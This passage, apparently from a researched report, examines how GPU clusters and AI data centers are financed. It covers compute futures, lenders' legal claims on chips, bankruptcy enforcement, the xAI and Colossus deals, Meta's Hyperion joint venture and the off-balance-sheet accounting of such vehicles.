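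The loan's coverage test, which starts by the end of 2026, gives lenders some earlier protection. In the example, the 1.35 minimum allows a $749 million loan. The neocloud could still cover its payments on that loan if rent fell to 79% of its original level, but it would fail the test as soon as rent fell at all. Lenders would then have a chance to renegotiate while the SPV could still pay them.

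### Rental indexes and futures

Several companies are trying to create a public price for GPU computing. The data company Silicon Data publishes a daily index of H100 rents and estimates rents up to 36 months ahead. In August 2026 it launched an estimate of GPU residual value, which is the present value of the future rent a chip should earn. This is useful to someone who plans to keep running the chip, but a lender selling unplugged servers would probably get less than the estimate.

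Another company, Compute Exchange, has opened a marketplace for used GPUs and publishes reference prices. According to Wing VC, it doesn't hold the chips or clear the trades, so its quotes aren't a record of completed sales.

The most ambitious plan is to trade futures, which let companies fix a price in advance. CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) describes one contract for the H100 and one for Nvidia's newer B200. CME, which runs some of the largest US futures exchanges, planned to start trading them on October 5, 2026. Each contract covers 730 GPU-hours, or one GPU running for an average month, and settles in cash against a Silicon Data rental index.

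A neocloud worried about falling rents could sell an H100 contract at $2.35 an hour. If the index settled at $1.70, the neocloud would receive 65 cents for each of the 730 hours in the month, or $474.50. That would roughly make up for the lower rent on one GPU.

CME could not launch the contracts until the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, finished its review. On September 21, the CFTC extended the review by 45 days, to November 9, because the contracts raised "novel or complex" issues, according to *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界. The extension ruled out the October launch. In late October, exchanges were still preparing to launch, according to Srinivasan's *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (2026).

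The CFTC is also looking at the whole market. In August, its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) gave the public 60 days to respond, and Srinivasan reports that it received more than 100 responses. The request doesn't propose new rules, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Great Question. Let’s Break It Down* (2026).

The CFTC's preliminary view is that computing may not yet be standardized or liquid enough for a normal futures market. Companies mostly negotiate prices privately, and the price of the same chip can vary greatly with the provider, region and contract. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the regulator asks whether it should allow contracts that settle against a price it can't independently verify.

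It also covers manipulation, which could be quite profitable. Suppose a large GPU provider has sold 25,000 futures contracts for one month, and the index depends on a small number of advertised prices. If the provider cuts its own prices and this lowers the index by 10 cents, it gains more than $1.8 million on the futures.

Bautzer (2026) reported in *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures* that CME's chief executive, Terrence Duffy, questioned the long review because the prediction market Kalshi already offered a similar product. His complaint about consistency may be fair, but it doesn't make the underlying prices any easier to check.

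The Hyperliquid Policy Center has proposed futures on the price of AI output as well as on GPU rents, according to EconoTimes' *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures* (2026).

Even if approved, the futures would not suit a loan like DDTL 5.5 well. CME planned to offer monthly contracts only 36 months ahead. A neocloud with a customer committed for three years already knows its rent for those months, so its risk from falling rents begins in month 37. It could hedge later months as contracts for them became available, but by then futures prices might already reflect low rents.

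The index could also move differently from the neocloud's own income. Finance Magnates' *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* explains that the Silicon Data indexes track on-demand prices, and a hedge may not work as intended if the index doesn't follow the capacity a customer uses. CoreWeave's early renewal suggests that long contracts can hold their price when on-demand rents are weak.

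Hedging can also use up cash. If rents rise, a neocloud that has sold futures must cover its losses on them right away, while its existing customer keeps paying a fixed amount. The neocloud might earn the money back when it re-lets the chips, but that could be two years later.

Wing VC objects that rental futures hedge the price of GPU time, not the resale price of the server, which is what matters to lenders who end up selling the hardware. Rent pays for a working GPU and the electricity, cooling, networking and engineers needed to run it. A used server is sold without those services, and its price also depends on its condition and whether it fits the buyer's building.

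The two prices could move in opposite directions. If power becomes scarcer, customers may pay more for GPUs that are already running, while buyers pay less for uninstalled servers because they have nowhere to plug them in. Suppose lenders seize the example cluster expecting to sell the removed servers for 50% of their original cost, but get only 30%. They receive $200 million less than they expected, and if H100 rents haven't fallen, the futures pay them nothing to offset the shortfall.

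## Taking and enforcing a claim on the chips

Lenders can sell or re-let a neocloud's chips only if their legal claim holds up against the neocloud's other creditors. In the United States, most of the rules come from Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model law on secured lending that every state has adopted with some variations. Article 9 covers rights to payment and movable property such as servers, while state real estate law covers the building. Bankruptcy can stop lenders from enforcing their rights under either set of laws.

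### Making the claim hold

A lender starts with a security agreement, in which the SPV grants the lender a claim on the collateral. The agreement can describe the collateral as "all equipment" but not as "all assets." The claim attaches to a chip only once the lender has provided money and the SPV has acquired rights in the chip.

To protect this claim against other creditors, the lender has to "perfect" it. For chips, this usually means filing a financing statement, a short public notice that names the borrower, the lender and the collateral. The lender files it in the state where the SPV is registered, which may be Delaware even if the chips are in Texas.

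A notice filed under the wrong company name may be worthless, and a correct one lapses after five years unless the lender renews it. DDTL 5.0 runs from May 2026 to November 2031, so a notice filed at signing would lapse about six months before the loan matures. If the SPV went bankrupt while the notice was invalid, the lenders could end up as ordinary unsecured creditors.

Lenders need control of a bank account to secure their claim on it, because filing doesn't work for bank accounts. They usually get control through an agreement with the account bank, like the one CoreWeave's lenders have.

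The SPV also assigns the customer contract to the lenders as collateral. After a default, the lenders can tell the customer to pay them directly. But they generally get no better rights than the SPV had, so a customer that could withhold payment for poor service can still do so. Article 9 overrides most contract terms that forbid assigning payments, but it doesn't require a customer to accept a new operator. Lenders therefore ask the customer to sign a consent agreeing to warn them of problems, give them extra time to fix those problems and accept a qualified replacement operator.

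GPU lenders need a similar agreement with the landlord. According to the Compute Law Blog, landlords usually waive any right to own the server racks and other equipment that a tenant installs. GPU lenders also need permission to enter the building, keep the cluster running for a while and remove the servers. Without that permission, they could have a valid claim to the servers but be unable to reach them.

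Clifford Chance (2026) recommends requiring the landlord's consent before a tenant transfers a data center lease to an unrelated company, with consent based on the new tenant's credit rating or net worth. This protects the landlord's lenders but could be a problem for the GPU lenders, because the best replacement for a failed neocloud may be another neocloud with a poor rating. The GPU lenders should negotiate an exception before they lend, while the landlord still wants the tenant.

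### Who else can claim the chips

| Rival | Where its claim comes from | When it can come first |
|---|---|---|
| A server maker that sold on credit | An unpaid purchase price, secured by the servers | If it files within 20 days of delivery |
| An earlier lender to the neocloud | A claim on chips that the neocloud later moved into the SPV | If that lender never released its claim |
| The landlord | The lease, or a state law on unpaid rent | In some states, unless the landlord waives it |
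| The building's mortgage lender | Servers that count as part of the building | Rarely, if the GPU lenders file before installation |

Lenders who pay for the chips also benefit from the 20-day rule, but an unpaid seller that files in time has priority over them. The second row matters for companies such as CoreWeave, which may buy equipment first and sell it to an SPV later. Transferring chips to a new owner doesn't automatically remove an old claim, so lenders should search for filings against the parent as well as the SPV.

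The mortgage lender's claim depends on whether the servers are fixtures, goods so closely attached to a building that real estate law treats them as part of it. A server that slides out of a rack probably isn't a fixture, but built-in cooling pipes and transformers are much more likely to be. Article 9 also favors equipment lenders when the goods are easy to remove and don't mainly serve the building. As a precaution, GPU lenders can file a second notice in the local land records.

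On-site power equipment is harder to classify. Ropes & Gray (2026) warns that whether it counts as real property, a fixture or personal property affects who has priority and how lenders can enforce their claims. If one group of lenders finances the generators and another finances the chips, the second group could enforce its claim on the chips but still lose the electricity that runs them.

Even when a deal is called a lease, the investor may not own the chips. SpaceX's auditor, PwC, treated xAI's later sale and leaseback of GPUs as a loan because xAI's subsidiary kept effective control of the chips, according to Fortune (2026). Courts apply a different test from auditors, but they aren't bound by what a deal is called either. An investor that thinks it owns leased chips can still file a financing statement in case a court decides it is only a lender.

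### How Germany differs

If the GPUs are in Germany, German law generally determines who owns them, according to Bird & Bird's *GPU-Based Financing in the Global Data Center Market*. German borrowers usually give security over equipment by transferring ownership to the lender while continuing to use it. No public register lists these transfers, so a second lender can't search for the first one's claim. Suppliers can also keep ownership until the buyer pays, without filing anything.

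A German lender that owns equipment as security usually can't repossess it when the borrower becomes insolvent. The insolvency administrator normally sells it and, by default, keeps 9% of the price to cover costs, or $36 million on a $400 million sale.

Some lenders in the United States use blockchain tokens to represent ownership of particular GPUs. Bird & Bird finds that neither German nor Dutch law recognizes such a token as proof of title, so lenders there can't rely on it.

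Lenders anywhere should restrict where the borrower can take the chips. Morales (2026) reports in *Lenders back SpaceX's $43 billion Nvidia GPU deal* that creditors worried SpaceX might put the GPUs in orbit, where nobody could repossess them. The five-year lease might not contain a written promise to keep them on Earth.

### From a missed payment to a new operator

After a default, the lenders' agent sends the SPV a notice. Loan agreements often allow a few days to make a late payment and about a month to fix other breaches, though some defaults, such as bankruptcy, usually have no cure period. If the SPV doesn't fix the problem, the lenders can demand the whole balance at once. In the earlier example, a neocloud that defaulted after three years of paying about $16 million a month would then owe $348 million immediately.

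Lenders often have good reason to wait before enforcing a claim. Quinn Emanuel warns that a default on one CoreWeave loan could trigger defaults on all its others, and CoreWeave might then be unable to pay rent on its data centers. Lenders who acted too quickly over a small breach could therefore damage their own collateral.

If lenders want a new operator, they can end the neocloud's management agreement and appoint a replacement. They can also take over the SPV, though its contracts may restrict a change of owner. Or they can ask a court to appoint a receiver, an independent person who runs the business during the dispute. Quinn Emanuel gives the example of an office complex with a $149 million mortgage, where a court appointed a receiver after the borrower defaulted.

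A GPU cluster is much harder to hand over to a new operator than an office building. The new operator needs electricity and cooling from the first day, so lenders want transferable power contracts. It also needs the software that assigns work to the GPUs and isolates faulty ones. If the neocloud's parent company owns that software, the lenders need a license that remains valid after a default.

Skilled staff are just as important. McNulty says that a cluster of 200,000 GPUs would have about 50 GPU failures a day at the failure rate Meta reported, and that repairs can take hours or days without specialized tools. If each failure disabled a different eight-GPU server, a month without repairs would put 12,000 GPUs, or 6% of the cluster, out of service. Failures could disrupt a big training job much sooner, because one bad GPU can crash work spread across thousands of others.

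Lenders can reduce this risk by naming a backup operator before they lend and setting aside money to keep key engineers. They also need a claim on the lease, or an agreement with whoever controls the site. Feeley expects that when neoclouds restructure their debts, most of the recoverable value will be in sites with power and grid connections, and creditors will value the GPUs "like inventory". If so, lenders with a claim only on the chips hold the less valuable collateral.

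### What bankruptcy changes

Once the SPV files for bankruptcy, an automatic stay stops lenders from seizing the chips, collecting the customer's payments or taking control of the accounts without the court's permission. The SPV can normally keep using the chips while it tries to reorganize. The customer usually can't cancel its contract just because of the bankruptcy, though it can refuse to pay for computing it doesn't receive.

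Lenders can ask the court to lift the stay or to protect them against a fall in the collateral's value, for example with monthly payments. But the court may decide that lenders are already protected if the chips are worth more than the debt. In the example, the cluster's book value after three years is $500 million, which is $152 million more than the loan balance. The cluster loses about $14 million of book value a month, so this cushion would be gone in 11 months even if no more interest accrued. In a real case, the cushion could disappear much faster.

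US bankruptcy law gives aircraft lenders stronger repossession rights than GPU lenders. Under a special rule, a bankrupt airline generally has 60 days to commit to its payments and fix its defaults. If it doesn't, the lenders can take the plane. No such rule covers GPUs, although they lose value much more quickly than aircraft.

The SPV structure should help the lenders if only the parent goes bankrupt. An SPV usually can't file for bankruptcy without an independent manager's vote, so the lenders may be able to act against it while a court protects the parent. They still couldn't freely seize anything the parent owned, including software or a lease in its name.

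This protection isn't certain. In 2009 the mall owner General Growth Properties took many of its SPVs into bankruptcy with it, although their properties were still earning money, and a New York court refused to dismiss the cases. Quinn Emanuel expects creditors of failed AI companies to argue that the transfer of assets to an SPV was really a loan, or that a court should pool the SPV's assets with its parent's. The separate accounts and invoices that DDTL 5.0 requires would help lenders argue against pooling.

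### Selling or renting out the chips

If there is no bankruptcy, or the court lifts the stay, Article 9 lets lenders sell, lease or license the collateral. They can repossess it without going to court if they avoid a "breach of the peace", which in practice means leaving if someone objects. A data center has guards and locked doors, so lenders would probably need the landlord's cooperation or a court order.

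Lenders must notify the borrower before selling the chips, and ten days' notice is generally enough. Every aspect of the sale must also be "commercially reasonable". A low price doesn't break this rule by itself, but a rushed or badly advertised sale might. In that case, the borrower or a parent company that guaranteed the loan could reduce or wipe out what it still owed.

Lenders can bid for the chips at a public auction, using the debt they are owed instead of cash. They generally can't sell the chips to themselves in a private sale unless the chips trade on a recognized market or have widely published standard prices, and used GPUs probably don't meet either condition yet.

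Export controls reduce the number of possible buyers. The US government requires a license to send many advanced AI chips to China and some other countries, and it has changed the rules repeatedly since 2022. When lenders make a loan, they therefore can't know which foreign buyers they could sell to several years later. Even when a license is possible, the example cluster would lose about $42 million of its book value during a three-month wait for it.

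Renting out the cluster where it stands avoids shipping the chips and keeps them generating revenue. But lenders would then depend on the new operator and future rents, much as they depended on the failed neocloud.

### xAI's $5 billion loan

The best-known example of lenders planning to take over a cluster is xAI's 2025 financing. Morgan Stanley launched the $5 billion package on June 2 to raise money for general corporate purposes (Fortune, 2025). It consisted of $3 billion of secured notes paying 12.50% and due in 2030 (Davis Polk, *xAI $3 billion senior secured notes offering*) and a $2 billion first-lien loan, meaning its lenders were first in line for the collateral (Davis Polk, *xAI $2 billion term loan facility*).

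Unlike CoreWeave's lenders, these investors were funding an AI developer that used its cluster mainly for its own models. They couldn't rely on payments under a take-or-pay contract with Meta or Microsoft, so the right to find another user for the cluster could have been very valuable.

McNulty's article seems to be the only public description of the lenders' right to take over Colossus and rent it out. Davis Polk's short summaries don't mention the right. It wouldn't have let lenders ignore the automatic stay if xAI had filed for bankruptcy.

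The debt came to $25,000 for each of the 200,000 GPUs. If lenders had rented out every GPU at the March 2026 H100 price of $2.35 an hour, they would have collected about $4.1 billion a year, enough to repay the $5 billion in about 15 months. At the October 2025 price of $1.70, repayment would have taken about 20 months. Interest, running costs and idle machines would have lengthened both periods, but lenders who could keep the cluster running would still have had a good chance of recovering their money.

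Another AI company, Anthropic, later rented the capacity of Colossus 1, which by then had more than 220,000 GPUs, for a reported $1.25 billion a month, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. Four months of that rent would total $5 billion. The rent works out to about $7.80 per GPU-hour, more than three times the March H100 price, so lenders probably shouldn't count on getting that much in a crisis.

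The Anthropic deal shows that an owner can find a new user for a whole cluster, but the conditions were unusually easy. The owner was still in business, and xAI had already moved its own training to Colossus 2. Anthropic was committed for only 180 days, after which the contract allowed cancellation with 90 days' notice. A lender relying on such a contract to cover several years of debt payments would soon need another customer.

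The xAI lenders never had to enforce their claim. In March 2026, Morgan Stanley was telling lenders that X and xAI would repay about $17.5 billion of debt in full, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s X, xAI to Repay $17.5 Billion Debt as SpaceX IPO Nears* (2026). SpaceX paid off the debt with a $20 billion bridge loan, which is short-term borrowing meant to last until a company can raise other money, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX used a $20 billion bridge loan to slash Musk’s debt costs*. The repayment almost certainly ended the lenders' right to take over Colossus, although McNulty described that right in May as if it still applied.

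### The disputes lawyers expect

Quinn Emanuel expects many disputes over what GPUs are worth. Some loans limit the debt to a percentage of the collateral's value. If the value falls too far, the lender can make a margin call, which requires the borrower to pledge more assets or repay part of the loan.

Suppose the limit in the example is 70%, and the neocloud owes $348 million after three years. If an appraiser values the running cluster at $500 million, the limit is $350 million and the neocloud is just within it. If the appraiser values the same servers at $400 million after removal, the limit is $280 million and the neocloud has to cover the $68 million excess. The loan agreement should therefore specify which kind of value to use and who chooses the appraiser.

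Margin calls may be less common in CoreWeave's loans. The DDTL 5.5 agreement, for example, doesn't seem to require regular appraisals, so a dispute under it would more likely be about the coverage test or the customer contracts.

Quinn Emanuel expects borrowers to contest margin calls and seizures by arguing that the lender's valuation was wrong, that the lender gave up its rights by waiting, or that it sold the chips unreasonably. A lender that gives a borrower more time can guard against the argument about waiting by stating in writing that it is keeping its rights. A guarantor may also challenge a sale. One such guarantor is Broadcom, which, according to Chicago Booth, has promised to cover the shortfall if a vehicle that leases chips to Anthropic has to sell them for less than its debt.

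Take-or-pay contracts could lead to lawsuits even earlier. Quinn Emanuel lists arguments a customer might use to get out of one, including poor service, late delivery, obsolete technology and events outside its control. Poor service and late delivery are probably the strongest, because the contracts usually contain specific promises about both. US courts are generally reluctant to release a company from a contract just because it has become unprofitable, so a customer would have trouble leaving only because better chips had appeared.

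These cases would be unusually important because neoclouds have so few customers. OpenAI alone has committed to buy $22 billion of computing from CoreWeave. If a customer that large withheld payment during a lawsuit, the SPV could run out of money long before a court ruled.

The lawsuits that Quinn Emanuel found in early 2026 were about what companies had told investors rather than claims on the chips. On January 12, a shareholder sued CoreWeave in federal court in New Jersey, claiming that it had overstated its ability to meet demand. The complaint alleges that CoreWeave's building partner began flagging delays at a data center meant for OpenAI in Denton, Texas, nine months before CoreWeave lowered its revenue forecast. Two days later, bondholders sued Oracle in New York, claiming that the documents for an $18 billion bond sale hid how much more the company planned to borrow.

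More cases of this kind seem likely. Johannesson argues in *A Look At Litigation Risks From Financing The AI Buildout* that a company's accounts can differ from its real exposure to a project, which could become an issue in securities disputes.

No seizure of a large GPU cluster seems to have become public by early December 2026, so nobody knows how well these claims would work in practice. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* describes Nvidia-backed cloud companies as coming under pressure, and Quinn Emanuel notes that private credit funds usually settle disputes with borrowers through negotiation or confidential arbitration. So a neocloud could already have defaulted on a GPU-backed loan and renegotiated it without the public finding out.

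## Companies set up to own data centers and lease them out

CoreWeave owns the special-purpose vehicles (SPVs) that hold its chips. A company can also rent a data center, or the chips inside it, from an SPV owned mostly by outside investors. The SPV borrows most of the cost and repays its lenders from the rent.

Coulton and colleagues describe the usual arrangement as a joint venture between financial investors and a developer, which may be the hyperscaler that will use the site. The investors normally borrow much of the money for their share, on terms that depend on how well the contracts protect their return. The site's user often has to commit to more than paying rent so that the investors can borrow cheaply.

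These promises can differ widely. Meta's Hyperion deal and xAI's Colossus 2 deal both date from October 2025, but the first pays for a campus that should last for decades and the second pays for chips that may last about five years.

### Meta's Hyperion campus

Meta had already started building Hyperion in Richland Parish, Louisiana, when it brought in funds run by Blue Owl. It put the land and the unfinished buildings into a joint venture, according to Meta (2025). The Blue Owl funds contributed about $7 billion in cash, and Meta took about $3 billion out of the venture. The funds own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%, and they agreed to split about $27 billion in development costs in the same proportions. That sum covers the buildings and the long-lived power, cooling and network equipment, but not the chips.

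Blue Owl's share of the development costs is $21.6 billion, but Beignet, the vehicle that issued the bonds, borrowed more than $27 billion. The difference probably covers interest and fees until Meta starts paying rent in 2029. Quinn Emanuel puts Blue Owl's own equity at about $3 billion, so bond investors supplied roughly nine-tenths of the outside money. BlackRock bought more than $3 billion of the bonds, making it one of the largest buyers after Pimco, according to Fortune (2025).

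Meta reported an initial lease commitment of $12.31 billion, or about $3.1 billion a year, in its filing for the first quarter of 2026. Each lease lasts four years, and Meta can renew it for up to 20 years in total. Four years of rent would cover less than half of Beignet's debt, even if all of it went toward principal. The lenders therefore wanted protection in case Meta left early.

Meta provided a residual value guarantee for the campus. If Meta ends a lease or doesn't renew it, and certain other conditions are met, it has to pay any amount by which the property's value at that time falls below an agreed threshold. The thresholds for the whole campus start at about $28 billion and decline over time. The guarantee set off a "heated bidding war" among lenders, according to Bloomberg's *Meta's Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025).

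Suppose Meta leaves the whole campus in 2033, when the threshold has fallen to an assumed $25 billion:

| Value of the campus | Meta pays | Total for the venture |
|---|---|---|
| $35 billion | Nothing | $35 billion |
| $25 billion | Nothing | $25 billion |
| $15 billion | $10 billion | $25 billion |
| $5 billion | $20 billion | $25 billion |

Meta can leave cheaply only if somebody else wants the campus. If it left because demand for AI computing had collapsed, it might owe many billions of dollars for a site it no longer used.

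The guarantee covers only the first 16 years, while the bonds run until 2049, but the lease terms narrow this gap. findvalue23's *Study*, an investor's post that draws on S&P's summary of the terms, describes five four-year lease periods starting on June 1, 2029. If Meta renewed for the fifth period, it would owe rent until 2049, when the last bonds are due. If it left at the end of the fourth, the guarantee should apply.

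If Meta left and the campus had lost value, the owners' equity would take the first loss. Bondholders would lose money only if the threshold fell faster than the debt owed to them, or if Meta couldn't pay or successfully disputed the claim. Quinn Emanuel expects disputes over who appraises the campus and whether any comparable sites exist for such a specialized property. Investors might also claim that Meta declined to renew in bad faith, in order to shift losses onto them.

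Meta used the same structure in July 2026 for a 1 GW campus in El Paso, Texas. According to Meta (2026), funds managed by BlackRock will own 80% of the venture, and $12.5 billion of debt will help pay for the roughly $14 billion project. The guarantee has an initial threshold of about $13 billion. In both deals the threshold starts slightly above the debt, which suggests that the guarantee is mainly meant to ensure the lenders are repaid.

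### xAI's Colossus 2 chips

xAI planned to raise $20 billion in October 2025, partly through an SPV that would buy Nvidia chips and rent them to xAI, according to Bloomberg's *xAI to Raise $20 Billion After Nvidia and Others Boost Round* (2025). Verdict gives the split as about $7.5 billion of equity and up to $12.5 billion of debt, with a five-year lease. The lenders' collateral was to be the GPUs and not xAI's other assets. The investment firm Valor led the equity investment, and Apollo and Diameter took part.

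xAI already owned the land, and the SPV paid only for chips, according to IBTimes UK's *Musk's Net Worth Nears $500B Again*. Equity made up almost 40% of the planned funding, compared with about a tenth at Beignet. Lenders had good reason to want the bigger cushion, since chips lose value much faster than buildings and xAI had much weaker credit than Meta.

In the first stage, a Valor vehicle bought $5.4 billion of equipment and leased it to an xAI subsidiary, as de la Maza described in *Apollo funds back $3.5B GPU lease to power xAI compute and scale*. The lease is triple-net, and Apollo's funds led $3.5 billion of the financing.

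SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and its share prospectus gives more detail on what xAI owes. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk's best friend could make more than $100 billion*, found three leases with Valor, signed in October, January and April. SpaceX guarantees the payments, which total close to $20 billion. The October figure of $20 billion was the funding xAI planned to raise, while the prospectus figure is rent, which must also give the investors a profit. The chips under these three leases therefore probably cost less than $20 billion.

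If xAI stopped using the chips, it would still owe the rent, and SpaceX would have to pay if xAI couldn't. The lease lasts for most or all of the chips' likely economic life, so the investors have less need for a residual value guarantee like Meta's.

Anthropic's rent of $1.25 billion a month is a less dependable source of income for SpaceX. According to a prospectus passage quoted by Willison (2026), the agreement covers capacity at Colossus and Colossus 2 and could run until May 2029, but either side can end it on 90 days' notice. If the Valor leases average five years, SpaceX owes Valor about $330 million a month, so Anthropic's payments could cover that rent almost four times over before power and other costs. If Anthropic left, SpaceX would still owe Valor the same rent.

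If SpaceX also failed to pay, the SPV's equity investors would lose first. Suppose the SPV had spent the full $20 billion on chips, borrowing $12.5 billion of it and repaying on the same schedule as the loan in the earlier example. After two years it would owe $7.9 billion, or about 40% of what the chips cost. The lenders could probably recover that much from a running cluster, but perhaps not if the servers had to be removed and sold. Since the SPV owns neither the building nor the power supply, keeping the cluster running would require an agreement with SpaceX or whoever controlled the site.

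SpaceX's shareholders have a further reason to worry about the rent, because Antonio Gracias, who runs Valor, sits on SpaceX's board. In the prospectus, SpaceX says the terms of its dealings with Tesla are no less favorable than it could get from an outsider. Robert Willens, an accounting expert at Columbia Business School, pointed out to Fortune that it doesn't say this about Valor. If the rent is too high, some of SpaceX's money is going to a director's firm for nothing in return. That wouldn't hurt the SPV's lenders, who benefit from higher rent as long as SpaceX can pay it.

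| | Hyperion | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What the investors own | Buildings, power and cooling equipment | GPUs |
| Equity | Blue Owl funds 80%, Meta 20% | Valor and other investors |
| Debt | More than $27 billion | Up to $12.5 billion planned |
| Lease | Four years, renewable up to 20 | Five years |
| Support for the rent or the asset's value | Residual value guarantee from Meta | Rent guarantee from SpaceX |
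| Main loser if the user leaves early | Meta, if the campus is worth less than the threshold | SpaceX, which still owes the rent |

### When the debt stays off the balance sheet

Whether an SPV's debts appear on the user's balance sheet depends partly on whether the user controls the SPV. Under US accounting rules, a company generally has to include the debts in its own accounts if it has the power to direct the activities that matter most to the SPV's results and also stands to gain or lose a significant amount from those results. Meta clearly has a lot to lose from Hyperion, so whether it has to include the debts depends on who has the power to direct those activities.

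Meta manages construction of the campus and will manage the property afterwards. But it decided that the activity that most affects the venture's results is "remarketing", which includes finding new tenants and selling buildings. Meta doesn't control those decisions, so it leaves the venture's debt out of its accounts.

This argument is slightly awkward because remarketing matters mainly if Meta leaves, yet Meta considers a payment under its guarantee improbable and has recorded no liability for it. Both judgments can be correct, since an unlikely event can still have the largest effect, and a new tenant might pay well for the campus. But someone who expected Meta to stay for 20 years would probably think that building and running the campus mattered more than replacing its tenant.

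Meta's auditor, EY, listed the accounting treatment of Hyperion as a key audit matter. The label marks a difficult judgment in the accounts and doesn't mean that EY disagreed with it, though GMT8 Press' *Meta spun off a $27 billion data center project* (2026) presents the listing as a warning to investors.

Under lease accounting rules, Meta records a lease liability only when the lease starts, and it counts renewals only if it is reasonably certain to use them. If Meta paid its initial rent for the full 20 years, it would pay about $62 billion, five times the commitment it now reports.

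The debt for xAI's chips ended up on SpaceX's balance sheet because PwC treated the sale and leaseback as a loan. Pau and Weinberg report in *SpaceX Debt Jumped to $23 Billion Last Year* that SpaceX recorded $4.5 billion of this debt at the end of 2025. Roytburg gives a later figure of $9 billion and infers that SpaceX wanted to keep the debt off its balance sheet but PwC refused. That may be right, but the accounting treatment alone doesn't show what SpaceX wanted.

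Even when the debt is off the balance sheet, the notes to the accounts describe the obligations. On March 31, 2026, Meta put its maximum possible loss on Hyperion at $45.99 billion:

| Part of the exposure | Amount | Where Meta reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Its stake in the venture | $2.37 billion | Balance sheet and notes |
| Rent for the initial leases | $12.31 billion | Notes |
| Maximum under the guarantee | About $28 billion | Notes |
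| Money it still has to put in | About $3.3 billion (the remainder) | Notes |

Only 5% of this exposure is on the balance sheet. A loss of $46 billion is very unlikely, though, because Meta would have to pay all the rent and then find that the campus was worth nothing.

Meta's many other leases that had not yet started totaled $182.88 billion at the end of March, more than three times the $58.75 billion of bonds on its balance sheet. The total had grown to $279 billion by the second-quarter filing, according to Arkolith's *Meta's $279B AI Leases Test the Balance Sheet*.

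By the end of 2025, the five largest US hyperscalers had signed $662 billion in data center leases that had not yet started, according to a Moody's count cited in *Off the Books* (Shaping Tomorrow, 2026). By November 2026, Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle were reporting about $1.3 trillion in such leases, according to *Leases Not Yet Commenced* (Sean, 2026). The two counts may not include exactly the same leases, but the total seems to have roughly doubled in less than a year.

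Moody's has warned that combining short initial leases with residual value guarantees can make a company's reported liabilities much smaller than what it is likely to pay. Quinn Emanuel reports that Moody's plans to adjust its ratings for this, so a hyperscaler might keep a debt out of its accounts and still have it count against its credit rating.

### Is it "shadow borrowing"?

Egemen Eren, Ingomar Krohn and Karamfil Todorov, the economists behind the March 2026 BIS note, base this label on how the hyperscaler ends up paying. A hyperscaler that owned its data center would pay for it up front, perhaps with borrowed money. With an SPV, it pays rent for years instead, and the SPV uses the rent to repay the debt. The hyperscaler gets the data center and makes the payments either way, but most of the debt appears in someone else's accounts. (The note gives the economists' own views, which aren't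 necessarily those of the BIS.)

Trouble could spread if an SPV had to refinance when lenders were nervous, if private credit funds all pulled back at the same time, or if a hyperscaler had to pay out on its guarantees. Banks could suffer too, because they provide credit lines to the SPVs.

Guarantees are especially worrying because several could come due at once. If demand for computing fell, Meta might want to leave both Hyperion and El Paso just as the campuses lost value. The initial thresholds of the two guarantees total about $41 billion.

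Sponsors reply that real risk passes to the investors. Meta (2025) says its short leases give it "long-term strategic flexibility". Coulton and colleagues name project risk and the risk that the user fails to pay as the main dangers for financial investors. A company that borrowed $27 billion in its own name would owe all of it even if it abandoned the campus. At Hyperion, Meta could leave after paying about $12 billion in rent and owe nothing more if the campus had kept its value. This could be very useful if Meta wanted newer buildings in 2033 while other companies still wanted the site for its power.

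But the guarantee puts most of the risk of a large fall in the campus's value back on Meta, and the lenders seem to have priced the bonds accordingly. S&P rated Beignet's bonds A+ years before the campus was due to open, which it is unlikely to have done if repayment depended on finding a new tenant in rural Louisiana. The more risk a hyperscaler passes to investors, the more they should charge for it, so the hyperscaler can't easily borrow cheaply and also be free to leave without further liability.

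The economists seem mostly right about Hyperion. Meta has kept much of the downside risk, though it has gained some flexibility that an ordinary borrower wouldn't have. "Shadow borrowing" fits Colossus 2 less well, because SpaceX already reports the deal as debt.

*The growing financial risks from this AI boom*, a 2026 opinion article in The Straits Times, compares Hyperion to the off-balance-sheet risks that preceded the 2008 financial crisis. The comparison is fair on disclosure, but many of the vehicles that failed then had financed long-term assets with debt that they had to renew every few weeks or months. Beignet's bonds last about 24 years and the rent should repay them gradually, so Beignet doesn't face the same danger of a sudden run.

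Some of the SPVs that build for Oracle are more exposed to refinancing risk. Quinn Emanuel describes a $38 billion loan package for two data centers in Texas and Wisconsin and an $18 billion loan for one in New Mexico. Both have four-year terms, so the owners will have to replace the loans soon after the sites open, perhaps by selling bonds backed by the finished buildings. Lenders can also lose interest quickly. By January 2026, JPMorgan was struggling to find investors for parts of the debt for Stargate, the data center program that Oracle is building for OpenAI.

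### When the building or the power is late

An SPV that is still building its data center has debt but no rental income, so a long delay can be disastrous. The contracts determine who pays for the delay.

At TeraWulf's data center in Barker, New York, most of the risk falls on TeraWulf and its bondholders. Fluidstack can cancel its leases if construction runs more than 180 days past the target date, and Google's promise to support the rent takes effect only once the building is finished and the lease has started. Fitch, which rated the bonds, called the construction schedule "a bit aggressive or accelerated".

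Meta took on much more of this risk at Hyperion. According to findvalue23, it has to pay full rent even if construction is late, and gets the money back gradually through credits. It also covers any costs above 105% of the budget. Suppose the campus went 20%, or $5.4 billion, over its $27 billion budget. The venture's owners would share the first $1.35 billion, and Meta would pay the other $4.05 billion. Since Meta owns 20% of the venture, it would also pay a fifth of the first part, bringing its share of the overrun to about 80%.

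Most SPVs have less generous tenants and rely on a contingency fund, which is money budgeted for unexpected costs, and on promises from their contractors. Cleary Gottlieb reports that rating agencies look closely at contingency budgets and contractors' experience. The contractor may owe the SPV liquidated damages, a fixed sum for each day it finishes late, usually up to a cap. If the contractor fails, a guarantee from its parent company or a bond from an insurer can help pay to finish the work.

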